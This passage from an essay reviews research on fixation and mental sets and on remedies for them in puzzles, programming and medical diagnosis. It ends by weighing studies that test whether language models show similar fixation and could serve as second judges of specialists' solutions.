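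People in the first group may also have learned something narrower than Neroni and Crilly intended. They had just seen a series of similar puzzles end with a shortcut, and the letter grids followed the same pattern. Shulman's students similarly learned to watch for the short path when they began a second series of mazes. This would be of little use to a doctor, whose cases don't come in such a predictable order. Neroni and Crilly also excluded 59 of their 168 recruits because they hadn't completed the tasks properly, which could have made the groups less comparable.

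The idea that people exempt themselves still fits the chess results well. The players who missed the short mate believed they were already looking for alternatives, so a player told to keep an open mind would think she was already doing so. The player who insisted he would have noticed the mate would probably have agreed with a warning about fixation but assumed it was meant for others.

A general warning also doesn't specify where to look. A player who takes it seriously may search for longer, but she will still start from the moves that come to mind. De Freitas and colleagues add that trying not to think of an idea can keep it in mind. They cite research by Deng and colleagues in which a prompt to revise ideas and make them more distinct made language models' ideas more varied but had almost no effect on people.

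### Breaks and switching between tasks

Psychologists call a break from an unsolved problem "incubation". Sio and Ormerod combined 117 studies of it in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found that it improved problem solving by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. If half of a group would solve a problem without a break, an effect of this size means roughly 61% would solve it with one.

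Breaks helped more when people had worked longer on the problem beforehand, and less when they did something demanding during the break. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest. The benefit was largest for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing uses for an object. It was smaller for puzzles that depend on a single insight, which are closer to the problems in this field.

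These studies measured whether people solved more problems after a break. An improvement might mean that the familiar idea had faded, but it might also mean only that people were less tired. Some problems may also bring the idea straight back, as Wiley suggested of her baseball puzzles. A chess player who returns to the smothered-mate position after lunch, for example, will see the same queen and knight that reminded her of that mate before.

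Lu, Akinola and Mason (2017) found that people who kept alternating between two creative tasks did better than those who switched once, at the halfway point, and those who switched whenever they liked. The last comparison suggests that people don't switch often enough when left to themselves. People who don't know they are stuck have no reason to stop, so a schedule may work better than their own judgment.

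### Describing parts without their uses

McCaffrey's generic-parts technique, published in 2012, is meant to reduce functional fixedness. The solver divides each object into parts and asks whether each part can be divided further and whether its description implies a use. If the description does, the solver replaces it with one based on shape, size or material.

One of his problems is to fasten two heavy steel rings together using a long candle, a match and a small steel cube. Most people try to stick the rings together with melted wax, which is too weak. With the technique, a solver would proceed roughly as follows:

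1. A candle consists of wax and a wick.
2. "Wick" implies burning, so she calls it a string.
3. A string consists of long fibres twisted together.
4. A string can tie things, so she scrapes off the wax and ties the rings together with the wick.

People trained in the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group, or about five for every three. This is a large improvement, but McCaffrey tested the technique on problems that depend on noticing an overlooked feature of an object. It is harder to see how it would help someone whose habit is a method, such as a chess player who misses the shorter mate despite knowing what a queen can do.

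### Handling real jars

In Luchins's experiments, people solved the jar problems on paper. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues gave some people real jars at a sink instead. In both experiments in *Einstellung defused* (2011), people who handled the jars persisted less with the long method than people who worked on paper.

One possible reason is that real jars make the long method more work. On paper, B − A − 2C takes a little subtraction, but at a sink it means filling a large jar and pouring from it three times. But extra effort did not make Shulman's mirror-drawing students give up the long path. Another possibility is that a person holding two jars can see what they would make together without first thinking of the sum.

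If the second explanation is right, experts might benefit from working with something they can move around, such as a physical model or a simulation. Researchers could test this by letting chess players move the pieces while they search. The players in Bilalić and colleagues' experiments did not do this.

### Programmers and their habits

In *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023) tested people working in their own field. They looked for Python developers who wrote code less efficiently although they knew a better way. For example, a developer might add up a list of numbers with a loop instead of using Python's built-in function for sums.

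Of 129 developers who answered a screening questionnaire, 57 showed at least one such habit. Those 57 averaged 25 months of Python experience, and the rest averaged 37. This fits the chess finding that more skilled players miss fewer good solutions, although the more experienced developers may simply have had longer to learn the recommended style.

Sergeyuk and colleagues tested two remedies that had worked with puzzles. In earlier experiments by Tukhtieva, people were less rigid with jar problems after the screen background changed from a plain colour to bright photographs. Other researchers had found that people relied less on an old solution after being told to forget it. Sergeyuk and colleagues gave developers four short tasks, followed by four similar ones. Between the two sets, some developers saw their code editor switch from light to dark or the reverse. Others saw the same switch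 and were also told that the earlier tasks were a warm-up and that they should forget them. The rest continued to the second set without a switch or an instruction.

Of the 39 developers who finished, only two switched to a better solution, and both were in the group that received no help. None of the 29 in the other two groups switched. With a sample of 29, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, but a large benefit is unlikely. The developers rated the colour change 0.97 out of 5 for helpfulness.

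The change of colours was much milder than Tukhtieva's photographs, because the researchers wanted something a real code editor could offer. Some developers may also have had little reason to change their approach. The researchers had asked for the most efficient code, but both versions worked, and one developer thought a more compact version would be harder to read when looking for errors. Help with finding alternatives will not change the mind of a developer who has already considered the alternative and prefers the old way.

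### Making doctors think again

Structured reflection is a more demanding remedy. A doctor writes down her first diagnosis, the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but hasn't found. She then lists what else the illness could be, repeats these steps for each possibility, and ranks all the diagnoses.

In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, 36 trainee doctors worked through some cases and then diagnosed new ones, a few of which looked like the earlier cases but had different causes. The second-year trainees did worse on these lookalikes. Their accuracy improved when they went through the cases again using structured reflection, though simply seeing the cases a second time may account for some of the gain.

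Unlike a warning, reflection gives the doctor specific work to do. It would have required the emergency doctor who diagnosed heart failure in the woman with tuberculosis to write down her weight loss as a finding that did not fit. But when reflecting, doctors can use only what they already know.

Cognitive forcing training teaches doctors to recognise biases and to follow rules that counter them, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Sherbino and colleagues tested this training on medical students in a controlled trial published in 2014 and found no reduction in diagnostic errors. The result fits Norman and colleagues' view that teaching people about biases does little. The students may have known too little medicine to benefit, so the trial doesn't show whether the training would help experienced doctors.

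A checklist of possible diagnoses supplies the alternatives directly. The family doctors in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial benefited from seeing a list of diagnoses at the start. Kämmer and colleagues (2021) found that such lists helped medical students when the correct diagnosis was on the list, but not when it was missing. Checklists are therefore of limited use for unconventional solutions, since whoever writes the list has to think of the solution first.

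### Helping people judge ideas

Someone judging an existing solution needs a different kind of help. De Freitas and colleagues suggest rewriting all proposals in the same format and hiding who or what produced them, so that polished writing doesn't pass for a good idea. This should reduce errors that come from style or source, but it would not help a judge who finds the idea itself strange. They cite no experiment testing whether it makes judgments more accurate.

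The order in which evaluators rate an idea's feasibility and novelty may also matter. De Freitas and colleagues describe research by Grumbach and colleagues in which evaluators selected more innovative ideas on average when they rated feasibility first, but their selections varied more when they rated novelty first. An organisation that wants one outstanding idea and can tolerate some failures might therefore prefer to ask about novelty first.

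The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from Lane and colleagues' field experiment. When an AI system gave written reasons, evaluators followed its recommendations more often but were no more discerning. Evaluators who got the same recommendations without reasons made better decisions than people working alone, perhaps because they had to look at the proposal themselves before deciding whether to agree. Withholding advice on some cases, as Wolczynski and colleagues did, might also keep people thinking, but their study included no wrong advice.

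De Freitas and colleagues also propose having an AI system make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. Such a case could have helped the chess specialists who rejected the pawn plan because of the bishop, if it had mentioned the distant knight. But a system that can argue well for any idea will also argue well for bad ones, so judges might accept more ideas without getting better at telling good from bad. A test would have to include bad ideas with equally persuasive arguments.

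*FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool that helps people develop ideas instead of dropping them at the first flaw. The tool lists an idea's weaknesses and suggests ways to fix each one. For example, if a designer wants to clean laundry with a lemon spray, it may list the spray's failure to remove all the dirt as a weakness and suggest adding ultrasound.

In an experiment with 20 design and engineering professionals, people using the system explored ideas in more depth than people using a version of ChatGPT, and experts in the field rated their ideas more highly. But the system generates 50 ideas itself at the start, so the better results may come more from those ideas than from any change in how the professionals thought. The experiment also didn't test how well they judged other people's ideas.

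### Who took part in the tests

Most of the successful remedies have been tried on students or volunteers solving puzzles.

| Remedy | Who was tested | Finding or judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Students and other volunteers | Finding | Mixed |
| Seeing one's own fixation | Students | Finding | Fewer kept to the long path |
| Breaks | Mostly volunteers solving puzzles | Finding | Small benefit on average |
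| Generic-parts technique | Students | Finding | 67% more problems solved |
| Real jars | Volunteers | Finding | Less persistence with the long method |
| New colours, with or without an instruction to forget | Python developers in their own field | Finding | No benefit |
| Structured reflection | Trainee doctors in their own field | Finding | Better second diagnoses |
| Cognitive forcing training | Medical students | Finding | No benefit |
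| AI recommendations without reasons | Evaluators of innovation proposals | Judging | Better decisions |

The two remedies tested on developers had worked on puzzles but failed at work, so the others may not work there either. None of these experiments tested whether a remedy helps leading experts recognise correct unconventional solutions.

### A language model as second judge

A developer might also ask a language model to judge solutions alongside the specialists. This would help most if the model and the specialists made different mistakes. But language models are trained on text that people, including specialists, have written, so they could reproduce the same habits.

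Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for mental sets in GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which can be solved by adding only 5 and 9 because 7 appears on both sides. Some sums came after examples that had no such shortcut. Scores mostly rose after these examples, whereas a mental set should have lowered them.

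The researchers nevertheless inferred a mental set, because the models took three steps instead of one when prompted to reason step by step. That is weak evidence, since the prompt asked for steps. The test also had only six problems of each kind, and the published answers to three of the 12 are wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, for example, the list gives 15 instead of 19. If the researchers marked the models against this list, a model that got everything right would have scored 67% on the sums with shortcuts and 83% on the others. GPT-4o got exactly these scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes.

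*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) provides better evidence. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which familiar details point to a wrong answer. In one, a patient is taking a blood thinner, which would normally raise the possibility of bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. About half the questions also offered the option of seeking more information.

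| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five physicians | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% |
| o1 | 48% |

Other models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Llama and Mistral, did worse. Some mistakes were bizarre. For example, o1 responded to an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb by suggesting a measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

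The comparison favours the physicians, because Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit weaknesses they expected in language models. They also included no matching questions without the misleading details, so it is unclear how many errors came from fixation on a familiar idea and how many from other weaknesses. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

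The pattern of errors is more relevant to using a model as a second judge. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%, almost the same as its score on the whole test. Its mistakes were therefore not concentrated where the physicians went wrong, which is desirable in a second opinion. With only 20 questions, though, its true score on such questions could be anywhere from about 32% to 70%.

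DeepSeek-R1 was also consistently wrong on eight of the 20 questions, choosing the correct answer in at most four of 15 attempts, so asking it again would seldom have revealed the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that all the best models were overconfident, in that they repeated answers more consistently than their accuracy justified.

A model like this should not overrule a specialist, since the physicians were more accurate overall, but it could help decide which solutions deserve a closer look. If a specialist rejects an unusual solution and the model accepts it, the developer could have someone check it step by step. She would also need to check a random sample of the solutions that both reject, since some of those may be correct.
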